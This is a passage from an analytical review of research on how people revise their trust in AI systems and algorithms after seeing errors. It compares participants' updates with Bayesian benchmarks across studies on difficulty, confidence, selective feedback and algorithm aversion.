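The maths result has the same gap. ChatGPT's flat record gives the failure rates of one system, but a likelihood ratio compares two. A user might be unsure whether she has a system that fails 18% of problems, easy or hard, or a weaker one that fails 20% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones. An error on a hard problem should make her suspect the weaker system, but an error on an easy problem should barely change her view. The flat benchmark is right only if every system she considers possible has a flat record.

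ChatGPT's accuracy may also have fallen slightly as human difficulty rose. Dreyfuss and Raux report a slope of −0.001 with a standard error of 0.001, or a fall of about 0.1 percentage points for each point of human difficulty. Given that standard error, the true fall could have been 0.2 points or slightly more. The participants' slope of 0.32 was probably still too steep, but perhaps by less than the comparison with a flat line suggests.

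Participants also could not have known about the flat record. For this reason, Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call projection an error. A typical user knows little about how an AI works, and human performance on a task is a sensible first guess at the AI's. Users could avoid the wrong assumption by ignoring human difficulty and learning about each task separately, but they would need far more evidence.

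Whether the guess is good depends on the AI, and ChatGPT 3.5 is three years old. In *The Shared Word*, Van Noord and Voors (2026) gave newer models 200 Dutch puzzles in which three clues point to one word, and collected three human answers to each. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was right on 95.3% of the 57 puzzles that all three people solved and 72.5% of the 43 that nobody solved. For GPT-4o, from 2024, the figures were 78.1% and 31.8%. For each percentage-point drop in the share of people who solved a puzzle, accuracy fell by roughly 0.2 points for Sol and 0.5 for GPT-4o, although three answers per puzzle measure difficulty only crudely. A user with the slope of 0.32 that Dreyfuss and Raux found would be about right on these puzzles.

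These rates can replace the invented ones in the opening example. Each calculation in the table starts with an 80% probability that the user has the better system and shows the probability after one error. The GPT-5.6 models ran at their highest reasoning setting.

| Better and weaker system | After an error on an easy item | After an error on a hard item |
|---|---|---|
| Invented good and bad systems | 17% | 67% |
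| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-4o | 46% | 62% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna | 74% | 75% |

If the alternative is GPT-4o, an easy error should lower confidence in the model more than a hard one, as projection predicts, but the difference is much smaller than in the invented case. If the alternative is Luna, a slightly weaker model from the same family, the two errors should lower confidence by nearly the same amount, even though both models do worse on the hard puzzles. A user would therefore be right to treat an easy error as especially damaging if they might have been given a much older model, but not if they were choosing between two strong current models. The easy-item rates are uncertain because Sol's errors there amount to fewer than three puzzles out of 57.

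Evidence from other tasks is mixed. *HUME* (2025), a comparison of people and models on text-embedding tasks such as classification, reports a correlation of 0.52 between human and model scores across 19 combinations of task and language, and 0.47 for GPT-5. This compares whole tasks, so a user can't use it to predict whether the AI will fail a particular easy question. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of AI systems that mark short school answers, found no reliable link between how well human markers agreed with each other and how well the AI agreed with them. Disagreement among markers is a different kind of difficulty, since it may reflect a vague marking scheme more than a hard question. Still, a user who applied her assumptions about difficulty in word puzzles to marking could easily be wrong.

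### When the AI states its confidence

How much an error reveals may also depend on how confident the AI was. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers studied how people learn from this. Their 200 participants watched moving dots in two colours, saw which colour an AI picked as more numerous and how confident it was, and judged whether it was right. They got feedback after each of 50 trials. The two colours were equally numerous, so the confidence score was the only useful clue.

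The AI was right half the time in all four conditions, but its confidence differed. It was about right on average in one condition, too high in another and too low in a third. In the fourth, it was reversed, so the AI was less confident when it was correct. Participants' accuracy rose from 55–62% in the first ten trials to 86–88% in the last ten in the first three conditions, and from 42% to 69% in the reversed condition.

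Li and Steyvers fitted a model with two changing quantities. Baseline trust raises or lowers the AI's perceived accuracy at every confidence level, and confidence sensitivity determines how much a higher confidence score raises that perceived accuracy. Baseline trust changed more after errors when the AI was overconfident, and more after correct answers when it was underconfident (a learning rate of 0.51, against 0.14 after errors). Confidence sensitivity showed the opposite pattern with both AIs. In the other two conditions, the learning rates after correct and incorrect answers were more similar.

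They conclude that people learn fastest from the most informative outcomes, and that the most informative outcome with an overconfident AI is a confident error. Their own settings make that explanation unlikely. The overconfident AI's confidence centred on about 88% when it was right and 50% when it was wrong. Only about 1.4% of its errors came with a displayed confidence of 80% or more, so roughly seven in ten participants would never have seen one. More commonly, errors were informative because they exposed a wrong assumption about middling confidence. When the AI displayed 50%, people at first expected it to be right about 65% of the time, but it was almost always wrong.

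The study did not model how an ideal learner would learn from the AI's errors. Its only ideal observer already knows what the AI's confidence means, and serves as a ceiling of 97% accuracy. The learning rates come from a descriptive model fitted to participants' choices. Based on the published settings, the ideal observer's sensitivity to confidence would be 8 in the model's units in the three conditions without reversal, while participants ended between 2.7 and 2.9. This looks like underreaction to the confidence score, but careless responses would also lower the estimate, because participants answered only "correct" or "wrong" and the model treats inconsistent choices as a sign of uncertain belief. The comparison also doesn't show how much someone should have learned in 50 trials, since the ideal observer has nothing to learn.

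In the reversed condition, 44% of participants were still at most 60% accurate over the last 20 trials. Their fitted confidence sensitivity had fallen to about zero without turning negative. They may have neglected the feedback or been very sure beforehand that confident advisers tend to be right. Learning rates alone can't distinguish these explanations, for the same reason that later beliefs can't distinguish the strength of a person's prior from the weight they give to evidence.

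### Blatant mistakes

In *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman report four experiments on blatant mistakes, meaning those that even people with limited expertise confidently recognise. Participants who saw an algorithm make blatant mistakes were less likely to rely on it afterwards. In an estimation task with a predictive model and a reasoning task with a large language model, these mistakes reduced reliance more than mistakes that were equally wrong but harder to spot.

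An observer that counts errors, or measures only how far off each answer was, would treat mistakes a novice can see the same as mistakes that are harder to spot. If good systems seldom make the first kind, an observer whose likelihoods depend on the kind of error would count those mistakes more heavily against the system. But people may have missed some of the harder mistakes, and so had less evidence against the system to react to. In addition, the measured outcome was a choice, which can depend on how bad people expect the next mistake to be as well as on how likely they think it is.

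In the same two experiments, participants avoided another person after a blatant mistake much as they avoided the algorithm. In contrast, the classic paper *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after the same mistake. Müller-Trede and colleagues also directly replicated an influential study, and their results suggest that blatant mistakes contributed to the algorithm aversion it found.

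Even when people react more strongly to an algorithm's mistake than to the same mistake by a person, the two mistakes may not be equally informative. A person may learn from an error, but someone who believes that algorithms can't learn should expect an algorithm to repeat it. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found in seven preregistered studies that consumers often avoid algorithmic advice because they assume, in many cases wrongly, that algorithms can't learn from mistakes. Telling them that the algorithm could learn reduced the avoidance. This changed their beliefs about algorithms without changing how they weigh evidence.

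### Telling a wrong likelihood from a wrong use of it

A user can move too far after an error because she has the wrong likelihoods, or because she gives the right ones too much weight. These faults can also offset each other. If how hard a question is for humans is in fact irrelevant, an error should take the earlier user from 80% to 61%. But she believes that good systems fail 1% of easy questions and bad ones 20%, so by her own beliefs an easy error should take her to 17%. She also underweights evidence, applying only the square root of the likelihood ratio, so she reports 47%.

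She overreacted relative to the AI's real failure rates, since her reported probability fell 33 points instead of 19. But she underreacted relative to her own beliefs about those rates, which implied a fall of 63 points. Her wrong likelihoods alone would have put her 44 points too low, and her cautious updating offset 30 of those points. Her two reports are not enough to separate these effects, because someone who thought an easy error was only 4.5 times as likely from a bad system, and who updated perfectly, would report the same 80% and 47%.

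A researcher can separate the effect of a wrong model from that of wrong updating by asking participants, before any error occurs, how many of 100 good systems and how many of 100 bad ones would fail a given question. The researcher then computes one ideal observer from those answers and another from measured failure rates. The difference between the two observers' estimates is the effect of a wrong model, and the difference between the first observer's estimate and the participant's report is the effect of wrong updating. Careless answers would distort these measures, as they do with "what if" questions about the prior.

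Another way is to tell participants the failure rates, as Massey and Wu did with the contents of their bins. If participants know and believe that good systems get 15.5% of questions wrong and bad systems 40%, regardless of difficulty, anyone who still reacts more to easy errors is misusing the evidence. None of the experiments in this section told participants the failure rates.

A third design changes people's model of the AI and keeps the evidence the same. The black-box description did roughly that, since the AI's success rates were identical in both groups. Participants' final beliefs about its performance on easy and hard problems were correlated in the Morgan group but not in the black-box group, which suggests that the description changed what people thought success on one kind of problem implied about the other. But the black-box description also lowered initial expectations, and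 participants who expected less delegated less to the AI and so saw fewer of its results. Dreyfuss and Raux found that the difference in all-AI choices remained after they controlled for initial beliefs, but a cleaner design would show both groups the same outcomes.

Comparing AI with people also helps, because a way of reasoning that works for one may fail for the other. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted the choices of a generative AI or of other people. They projected their own choices onto both to a similar degree, but their average predictions were substantially more accurate for people. One would expect this if people reason the same way about both and the AI differs from them more than other people do. The result doesn't rule out faulty updating, since participants made predictions but didn't revise them after an error.

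## When the person cannot see every error

In most of the examples so far, the user knew when the AI was wrong. At work, an error can be recorded in the log without the user noticing it. An ideal observer who learns from the log then has evidence that the user never had.

Suppose a user's reliability belief is 80%, with a prior strength of 10. Her assistant makes an error, but the answer looks plausible and she accepts it without checking. A researcher who applies the one-step rule to the log expects her belief to fall by 7.3 points, and when it doesn't, he concludes that she ignored an error. But she saw only an answer that looked fine. If 98% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones look fine to her, then given what she saw, there is an 87% chance that this one was right.

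The one-step rule still works here if *q*, the probability that the AI was right given what she saw, replaces the 1 or 0 for a known outcome:

new mean = m + (q − m)/(n0 + 1)

With q = 0.87, her belief should rise by 0.6 points.

A user can also misjudge the assistant from the answers she does check if she forgets how she chose them. Suppose the assistant gives her 100 answers, ten of them wrong. She checks only the six that look wrong to her and finds that four are. If she treats those six as a fair sample, her estimate of the assistant's accuracy drops from 80% to 62.5%. An observer who also counts the 94 answers that looked fine as evidence, using the same rates as before, ends at 88%, close to the 89% of an observer who has the whole log. So a user who reports 62.5% has overreacted, although the errors she counted were real.

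### Feedback only on delegated tasks

Often a user learns how good the AI is only when she uses it, as in the 60-problem experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux.

Suppose many users can do a task themselves with 65% accuracy. They all start out believing that an AI is right 80% of the time, which is true, and their prior strength is 4. One in five sees an error on the first delegated task, which lowers her belief to 64%. If we ignore the value of trying the AI again, she goes back to doing the task herself and gets no more evidence. Even if everyone else ends at 80%, the group average is below 77%. A researcher who had recorded the AI's answers to every task would expect the early quitters' beliefs to recover and would call their lasting low opinion an overreaction, even though 64% is exactly right given what they saw.

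*Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (De Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) presents a mathematical model of a doctor who decides, patient by patient, whether to do a biopsy. She combines her own judgement with a machine's recommendation and does the biopsy if disease is likely enough. The machine is either better or worse than she is, and she knows how often each kind would err but not which kind she has. She learns whether the machine was right only if she does the biopsy. If she sends the patient home, her belief about the machine does not change. De Véricourt and Gurkan call this verification bias.

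In an invented example of how learning can fail, 10% of patients have the disease, and the doctor does a biopsy whenever the chance of disease is at least 10%. She catches 80% of cases and raises a false alarm for 20% of healthy patients. A better machine catches 90% and raises a false alarm for 10%, while a worse one catches 60% and raises a false alarm for 30%.

Suppose the machine is the better kind and the doctor trusts it enough to follow it every time. Out of 1,000 patients, it flags 90 who have the disease and 90 who don't. Each correct alarm multiplies the odds that the machine is better by 0.90/0.60, or 1.5, and each false alarm multiplies them by 0.10/0.30, or 1/3. Together, one correct alarm and one false alarm halve the odds. Her confidence in the machine falls, even though she applies Bayes' rule correctly to every biopsy.

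Once her confidence in the machine is low enough, she returns to her own judgement and does biopsies on some patients whom the machine would have sent home. She then sees that it was right about healthy patients too, and her confidence recovers. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that she can go back and forth like this forever. With these numbers, this happens whenever fewer than about 23% of patients have the disease. If the machine is worse than she is and the disease is common (above about 58% here), she may instead become certain that the machine is better. ESMT Berlin (2023), the business school where both researchers work, concludes that people who keep overriding a machine may not be averse to algorithms.

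The result depends on the doctor learning nothing about the machine from the patients she sends home. She should learn from them, because the machine's recommendation is informative even when she can't verify it. In the example, a better machine gives the all-clear to 820 patients in 1,000 and a worse one to 670, so each all-clear should multiply the odds that she has the better machine by about 1.22. Over 1,000 patients, these increases more than offset the false alarms. In their online appendix, de Véricourt and Gurkan prove that a doctor who also updates on unverified cases always learns the truth. In this example, giving those cases more than 37% of their proper weight is enough.

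So the doctor who never learns applies Bayes' rule correctly, but only to part of her evidence, and is therefore a poor ideal observer. Her neglect is understandable, because to learn from the all-clears she has to know how common the disease is and how often each kind of machine raises an alarm. If this year's patients might be healthier, a low number of alarms is weaker evidence that the machine is good.

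In the model, selective feedback also magnifies an overreaction to errors. Suppose 30% of patients have the disease and she does a biopsy when the chance of disease is at least 30%. If she weighs the evidence from her biopsies correctly, she learns which machine is better. If she gives the better machine's errors more than about 1.4 times their proper weight, she goes back to hesitating forever, and above about 2.5 times she becomes convinced that the better machine is worse. If she found out whether every patient had the disease, she could give errors twice their proper weight and still learn which machine was better.

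### Judging the AI by whether it agrees

A user who gets no feedback can still compare the AI's answers with her own, as Peters and Scharlau's participants had to do once their practice rounds were over.

Suppose a user is 95% sure of her answer to a question with two possible answers, and an AI she believes is 80% reliable gives the other one. The probability that she is wrong and the AI is right is 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04, and the probability that she is right and the AI is wrong is 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19. Given that they disagree, the probability that the AI is right is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.19), or 17%. With a prior strength of 10, her estimate of the AI's reliability should fall by (0.80 − 0.17)/11, or 5.7 points, which is about 78% of the 7.3-point drop that a confirmed error would cause.

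Now suppose she is right only 70% of the time when she says she is 95% sure. The two probabilities become 0.24 and 0.14, so the AI is right in 63% of such disagreements. The warranted fall is only 1.5 points.

| How often she is right | Chance the AI is right when they disagree | Fall after a disagreement | Rise after an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 0 points | 0 points |
| 70% | 63% | 1.5 points | 0.9 points |
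| 80% | 50% | 2.7 points | 1.3 points |
| 95% | 17% | 5.7 points | 1.7 points |
| 100% | 0% | 7.3 points | 1.8 points |

If this overconfident user lowers her belief by 5.7 points, she lowers it almost four times as much as her real accuracy justifies. But she weighs the disagreement correctly given how sure she is of herself. Her mistake is that she overestimates her own accuracy, and a researcher who doesn't measure how often she is right will think she overreacts to the AI.

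Seeing more questions doesn't correct the mistake. A user who is right 70% of the time and an AI that is right 80% of the time agree on 62% of questions, if their errors are independent. If she believes she is right 95% of the time, she expects to agree with an AI of reliability *r* on 0.95r + 0.05(1 − r) of questions. That equals 62% when *r* is 63%, so her estimate of the AI's reliability settles at 63%, 17 points too low, even if she updates perfectly. Underconfidence has the opposite effect. If she thought she was right only 60% of the time, she would expect even a flawless AI to agree with her on 60% of questions, so she would come to believe this AI was nearly perfect.

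Independence is a strong assumption, since people and AI systems can get the same tricky questions wrong. When they share mistakes, a disagreement favours the more accurate of the two more strongly than it would if their errors were independent. Suppose the user really is right 95% of the time, and she and the AI are both wrong on 3% of questions instead of the 1% that independence implies. The AI is then right in only 11% of their disagreements instead of 17%.

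### Guessing ages without an answer key

The experiment in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* gave its 377 participants no feedback. (DGP stands for "data-generating process", here the process that produces the AI's recommendations.) Participants looked at 160 photographs of faces and stated the probability that the person in each was over 21. They then saw an AI's recommendation, either "more likely over 21" or "more likely under 21", and could revise their estimate, but they never learned anyone's age. The AI was right 76% of the time, while participants' first estimates were on the correct side of 50% for 62% of the faces.

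Participants' first estimates were also overconfident. The median participant had a mean squared error of 0.267, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. Many disagreements that looked to participants like clear AI errors must therefore have been the participants' own errors.

This matters for the paper's analysis of apparently obvious AI mistakes. The analysis counts a round as such a mistake if the participant's first estimate was at most 10% or at least 90%, the AI contradicted it, and the participant then moved by five points or less. The participant must also have revised at least once before, which excludes people who never revise. There were 3,122 such rounds, about 5% of the total. On the next face, participants moved towards the AI's recommendation by 3.6 points on average, compared with 7.1 points after other rounds. Adding controls reduced this difference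 from 3.5 points to 0.7. The remaining difference is small but would not easily arise by chance.

Even a drop of 0.7 points, about a tenth of the usual movement, needn't be an overreaction. Suppose an observer believes that the AI is 76% reliable, with a prior strength of 20, and is 95% sure of an answer that the AI contradicts. Her estimate of the AI's reliability falls by about 3 points. If she has no idea about the next face, the AI's recommendation then moves her by 23 points instead of 26, which is also about a tenth less. The drop would be smaller if she held her belief about the AI's reliability more firmly or knew that she was overconfident.

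After the last face, participants who had been told nothing about the AI estimated that it had been right 67% of the time. Those whose instructions said it was right about 76% of the time estimated 68%. The AI had agreed with participants' first estimates on 62.5% of faces, which is the answer someone would give if she judged the AI only by agreement and never doubted herself. Some participants may have been doing this. But people who half remember a number also tend to give answers closer to the middle, and the survey results aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

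The paper is mainly about how far people's estimates of age moved. Half the participants learned that the AI labels about 83% of people over 21 as "over 21" and, by implication, about 30% of those under 21. An observer who treats the AI's recommendation as independent evidence would multiply the odds by roughly 2.8 after an "over 21", which can't raise an estimate of 10% or less above 24%. Participants who started in this range, averaged over both groups, went from 2.5% to 31.8%, so by this standard people overreact to contradiction when they are sure. They underreact when they are unsure, moving only 8 points from a first estimate between 40% and 50%, where the observer would move about 24.

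Overconfidence could explain the first half of that pattern. If people who say 2.5% are right only 70% of the time, an "over 21" should move them to 54%, and moving only to 31.8% would be too little.

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* gives a more general reason for caution. The participant and the AI judge the same photograph, so the right likelihood ratio is the one for similar faces, which nobody told participants. Someone who thinks heavy make-up easily fools the AI can reasonably ignore it when she sees a made-up face. Any revision from one estimate strictly between 0% and 100% to another is correct under some assumption about the AI. Only a move away from 0% or 100% is inconsistent with Bayes' rule, and people who made one may have meant "almost certain" by their first answer.

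A simpler rule than Bayes' described the average revisions well. The person keeps her own estimate if the AI's recommendation is on the same side of 50%, and otherwise moves a fixed share of the way to 50% (56% in the fitted rule). This rule captured 91% of the predictable variation, compared with 42% for a version of Bayes' rule with adjustable weights. Fitting a related rule to each person showed that those who thought the AI more accurate gave it more weight, and those more confident in their own estimates gave it less. The paper suggests that overconfidence may therefore make people's first estimates too extreme and then make them hold on to those estimates.

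### When the feedback may be wrong

Feedback that is sometimes wrong, such as a colleague's opinion of the AI's answer, falls between full feedback and none. The user then has to judge the AI and the feedback together.

Schulz, Streicher and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of mistrust*, tested this with imaginary news stations instead of AI systems. On each trial, either a blue or a green policy was better, and each of a station's five experts endorsed one of them. A helpful station's experts were right 75% of the time, a random station's 50% and an opposite station's 25%. A blue-biased station's experts endorsed blue 90% of the time when blue was better and 50% of the time when green was better. Participants knew that stations might be uninformative or biased, but had to work out what each one was like.

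An ideal observer interprets the same report differently depending on the station. If three of five experts endorse blue, the probability that blue is better is 75% when the station is helpful but only 19% when it is blue-biased, because more than three experts on a blue-biased panel usually endorse blue when it is better.

When participants learned the truth after every trial, they started out assuming that a station was helpful and came to treat the stations differently, broadly as the Bayesian model predicts. With noisy feedback, they still learned in a broadly Bayesian way but struggled to notice bias. The researchers fitted nine parameters to each person's answers, including the starting belief and a tendency to learn faster in one direction, so the good fit doesn't show that people changed their beliefs by the right amount each time.

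Even the ideal observer has trouble detecting bias from noisy feedback. With full feedback, it can keep separate tallies for trials on which blue was better and trials on which green was better. With noisy feedback, it has to guess which tally a report belongs to, and its opinion of the station affects the guess. Suppose three experts endorse blue and the feedback, which is right 70% of the time, indicates green. For someone who believes the station is helpful, the experts give odds of 3 to 1 for blue and the feedback gives odds of 7 to 3 for green. The combined odds are 9 to 7 for blue, so she concludes that the feedback was probably wrong and gives the station credit for being right. A user who starts out trusting an AI can explain away its errors in the same way without breaking Bayes' rule.

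### Advisers who contradict the odds

In the age experiment, nobody could say how sure participants should have been before they heard the AI. *Using Advice Without Considering Its Quality*, by Bregolin, Hopfensitz and Panova, removes this uncertainty with a task in which 307 participants guessed the colour of a ball from a jar of ten, of which six or seven were green and the rest blue. A computerised adviser was equally likely to be perfect or defective, and a defective one was right half the time. After a first guess with free advice, participants could buy advice from the same adviser for a second guess. Between the two guesses, they could judge the adviser only by whether it had named the likelier colour.

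With seven green balls, a perfect adviser says "green" 70% of the time and a defective one 50% of the time. If the adviser says "blue", the probability that it is perfect should fall from 50% to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.5), or 37.5%, and the chance that its next answer is correct should fall from 75% to just under 69%. If it says "green", the probability that it is perfect should rise to 58%. This is the earlier disagreement calculation with a prior strength of 2 and the jar in place of a user who is right 70% of the time.

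About half the participants didn't change their belief about the adviser at all. Whether it had said "green" or "blue" also made no difference to how often they bought its advice or how much they were willing to pay. Yet they did use the advice to guess the colour, and followed "green" more often than "blue", as they should. They seem to have learned about the ball from the advice without using what they knew about the ball to judge the adviser. Many also repeated their buying decision after a round in which they had guessed correctly, although every round had a new adviser and the old result was irrelevant.

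Since the jar fixes how sure people should be, overconfidence can't explain these unchanged beliefs, and underreaction is a fair description. With only six green balls, though, the correct change is about five points, which someone who rounds to the nearest ten might not report. Participants earned nothing for accurate belief reports, and some gave theirs only in a survey at the end. The mistake also barely lowered the chance of a correct guess. With seven green balls, following an adviser who had just said "blue" gives a 68.75% chance of being right on the second guess, against 70% for guessing green without advice.

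Bregolin and colleagues suggest that many people don't see agreement with the odds as a sign of quality. Such a person would draw no conclusion about an AI from disagreeing with it, while the overconfident user would read too much into the disagreement. To tell these two kinds of people apart, researchers need to record how confident people are before they see the AI's answer, and how often people with that level of confidence are right.

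## Judging reliance choices instead of stated beliefs

Many studies of AI errors record only whether people keep using the AI, not what they believe about it. To judge those choices, a researcher has to turn the benchmark for belief into a benchmark for action. The usual rule is to rely on the AI when the expected payoff is higher than from acting alone. If all correct answers are equally valuable and all errors are equally bad, a user should rely on the AI whenever her estimate of its accuracy is higher than her own accuracy.

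Suppose a user is right 75% of the time on her own, and one error lowers her belief in the AI's accuracy from 78% to 74%. She should always use the AI before the error and never use it afterwards. Her use stops completely, although her belief fell by only four points, the benchmark step for a static observer with a prior strength of 18.5. A larger fall in belief can also leave choices unchanged, as in the first section's example, where belief fell by ten points.

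In a group, the change in use depends on how many people are close to the threshold. When everyone's estimate of the AI's accuracy falls from 78% to 74%, the share who should use it falls from 65% to 45% if users' own accuracies are spread evenly between 65% and 85%. The share falls from 100% to zero if their accuracies all lie between 74% and 78%. A researcher can't tell from the drop in use alone how far the estimate fell without knowing how accurate people think they are.

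The threshold also depends on effort. If the user values the time she saves by using the AI as much as five more right answers per hundred questions, she should keep using it until her estimate of its accuracy falls below 70%.

### When some errors cost more than others

One kind of error is often much worse than another. Suppose a user checks 100 invoices, ten of them fraudulent. Alone, she misses two of the frauds and wrongly flags 18 of the 90 honest invoices, so she is right 80% of the time. She believes the AI would miss three frauds and wrongly flag six honest invoices, and so be right 91% of the time. A missed fraud costs ten times as much as a false alarm. If a false alarm costs one unit, her errors cost 38 and she expects the AI's to cost 36, so she should use the AI, but its advantage is small.

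If the AI then misses a fraud, and she concludes that it would miss four in ten instead of three, its expected cost rises to 46 and she should stop using it. If it instead raises a false alarm, and she concludes that it would wrongly flag seven honest invoices instead of six, its expected cost rises only to 37 and she should keep using it. In both cases, her estimate of its overall accuracy falls from 91% to 90%. A researcher who measures only that estimate would see the same change of belief lead to opposite choices, and might call one of them irrational.

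### The value of trying the AI again

The threshold rule leaves out what a user can learn by using the AI. Suppose after the error she thinks the AI's accuracy is equally likely to be 90% or 58%, so her reliability belief is 74%. She is still right 75% of the time on her own, and she can find out how accurate the AI is only by using it.

She should answer the question herself if it is the only one left, but if two are left, she should try the AI on the first. Doing so lowers her chance of getting that question right by one percentage point. But there is a 74% chance that the AI gets it right, which would raise her estimate of the AI's accuracy to 77.5%, and she would then gain about 2.5 points by using it on the second question. If the AI gets the first one wrong, she answers the second herself. Her expected gain on the second question is therefore 1.8 points, more than the one point she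 gives up on the first.

With 1,000 questions ahead, if she uses the AI for the first 20 and then picks whichever of the two looks better, she gets 0.2 fewer right answers on average during the trial but can expect about 67 more over the rest. So a user who quits at 74% may have updated her belief perfectly and still have made a poor choice.

How much a person can learn from trying the AI again depends on how sure she is of its accuracy. If she were certain that it was 74%, another try would teach her nothing about it. Another try would also teach her nothing more if she could see the AI's answers and the correct ones while working alone.

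### What the original experiments on algorithm aversion measured

The best-known evidence that people abandon algorithms after seeing them err comes from five studies by Dietvorst and colleagues. In the first, 361 people in a university laboratory played the role of a business school admissions officer. They used application details such as test scores and interview quality to forecast how well each student had done, as a percentile of the class. A statistical model built on the records of hundreds of past students made its own forecasts for the same students.

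Participants were in one of four groups. The first group had no practice stage. The second made 15 forecasts and saw the true percentile after each. The third saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the true percentiles, and the fourth made their own forecasts and also saw the model's. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth. The choice covered all ten forecasts and no feedback followed, so nobody could gain by trying the model to learn about it. Anyone who wanted to earn as much as possible should have picked the forecaster they expected to be within five percentiles more often.

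The shares choosing the model come from *An example data analysis*, which reproduces this first study's results from its public data. The other columns show participants' average estimates of how often each forecaster would be within five percentiles.

| What participants had seen | Chose the model | Estimated hit rate of the model | Estimated hit rate of their own forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% | 46.5% | 37.0% |
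| Their own forecasts | 63% | 47.6% | 27.2% |
| The model's forecasts | 26% | 28.2% | 32.7% |
| Both | 23% | 36.7% | 31.6% |

Participants would have earned $1.78 on average by using the model and $1.38 by using their own forecasts, so the real hit rates were about 18% and 14%. Seeing the model perform cut the share of participants who chose it from 64% to 24%, while seeing their own errors made no detectable difference.

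Dietvorst and colleagues subtitled their paper "People Erroneously Avoid Algorithms After Seeing Them Err". "Erroneously" here means choosing the forecaster that did worse, so everyone who chose their own forecasts counts as wrong, including the 35% who had seen no evidence of how either forecaster performed. Dietvorst and colleagues did not calculate what an observer with the participants' evidence would have believed.

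Their figures allow a rough version of that calculation. Participants who had seen only the model expected 28.2% of its forecasts to be hits, against 46.5% for those who had seen nothing and a true rate of 18%. A static observer who started at 46.5% and saw 15 forecasts with the model's real hit rate would end at 28.2% if its prior strength was 8.5. Participants who saw both forecasters expected 36.7%, which the observer would reach with a prior strength of 29. Participants had only just heard of the model, and if their priors were weaker than these values, they underreacted to its errors.

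The choice also makes sense for the people who saw only the model's forecasts, because they had learned nothing new about their own accuracy. An observer who began with the estimates in the table's first row, 46.5% for the model and 37.0% for itself, and then saw only the model's results would rate the model below itself whenever its prior strength was under 30. It would then choose its own forecasts and lose money because it still greatly overrated itself.

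The choices of the group that saw both forecasters are harder to defend. If an observer holds its two starting beliefs equally firmly, its estimate for the model stays above its estimate for itself. Participants' own average estimates also favoured the model, by 36.7% to 31.6%, yet 77% of them chose themselves. A minority with a very high opinion of the model could have raised its average. But across the five studies, most people who said they were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human, particularly if they had seen the model perform.

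Chance misled some participants. With hit rates of 18% for the model and 14% for people, and assuming independent hits, about 29% of people who compare 15 forecasts would score more hits than the model, and another 19% would tie with it. On average error, a more sensitive measure, 61 of the 90 participants in this group saw the model do better. Dietvorst and colleagues found that even these 61 chose the model less often than people who had not seen it perform.

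### Whether people lose confidence in algorithms faster

Dietvorst and colleagues' explanation is that people lose confidence in algorithms faster than in other people. Their largest study, with 1,036 online participants, offers a test of this. The task was to forecast how each US state ranked by number of airline passengers, and the model's errors were about half the size of people's.

Participants who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30.4 of the 50 states exactly right and themselves to rank 16.7. Those who had seen ten of the model's forecasts expected 15.2 from the model, and those who had seen ten of their own expected 8.4 from themselves. Confidence therefore fell by about 15 states for the model and eight for themselves. But the true figures were 6.0 and 2.2, so both initial estimates were far too high, and the overestimate was larger for the model. A static observer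 with a prior strength of 7 for both forecasters would have lowered its estimates by about 14 states for the model and 8.5 for the participants. By this measure, people held the two forecasters to much the same standard.

Estimates of the average error suggest the opposite. Participants who had seen nothing expected the model to miss by 5.1 ranks on average. Those who had seen both forecasters expected it to miss by 6.5, although the forecasts they had seen missed by only 4.4. An observer who averages its old estimate with new evidence would have moved down from 5.1, so these participants moved in the wrong direction. This is the paper's clearest sign of an unjustified loss of confidence, but it is uncertain, because a few very large guesses can dominate an average and because the corresponding estimate in a smaller study with the same task moved towards the truth, from 7.5 to 6.1.

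The same participants still expected the model to be more accurate than they were, missing by 6.5 ranks compared with their own 8.3. Their pay depended on the size of the error, so by these estimates they should have chosen the model. Among participants who expected the model to make a greater number of perfect forecasts than they would, 63% of those who had not seen it perform bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had. Seeing the model err seems to have changed some choices for reasons other than this belief.

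Antoniou's *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (2025) offers a way to describe the remainder. In her model, a person accepts a piece of work if its expected quality is higher than a taste parameter, which may differ between humans and algorithms. Suppose someone is right 75% of the time alone and dislikes using an algorithm as much as she would dislike losing three right answers in a hundred. She will stop using it when she believes its accuracy is below 78%. If an error increases that dislike, she can use the algorithm less even though her belief about its accuracy hasn't changed. In Antoniou's experiment, participants judged whether answers to economics questions were correct, and they didn't systematically favour answers attributed to human economists over those attributed to chatbots. This result doesn't show how people choose an adviser after an error.

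Choices can also change because people's confidence in themselves changes. In Dietvorst and colleagues' second study, all 206 participants saw both forecasters, but the rule for paying them varied. When a forecast within 20 percentiles was good enough to earn a dollar, fewer people chose the model than under the stricter payment rules. Participants under this looser rule were as confident in the model as the others were, but more confident in themselves, because the task looked easier.

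### Replies that compare the AI with the alternative

*Understanding Algorithm Aversion* (2022) reports experiments in which people chose between an AI and a human forecaster after learning how large a previous error had been. Their aversion to the AI disappeared as the AI's error became smaller or the human's became larger. People turned away from the AI when its error was larger than the error they expected from a human, not merely when it had done worse than they expected. Another version of the paper adds that people did not abandon the AI when they learned that both forecasters had made the same error, and concludes that participants were "quite rationally updating" their view of the two forecasters' relative competence.

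These choices fit the threshold rule, which depends only on whether the AI is better than the alternative. They are weaker evidence about how well people update their beliefs, because someone who lowers her estimate of the AI twice as far as she should will still choose correctly if the true difference between the forecasters is large enough. The experiments therefore show that people respond to relative error in the right direction, but not that their beliefs move by the right amount.

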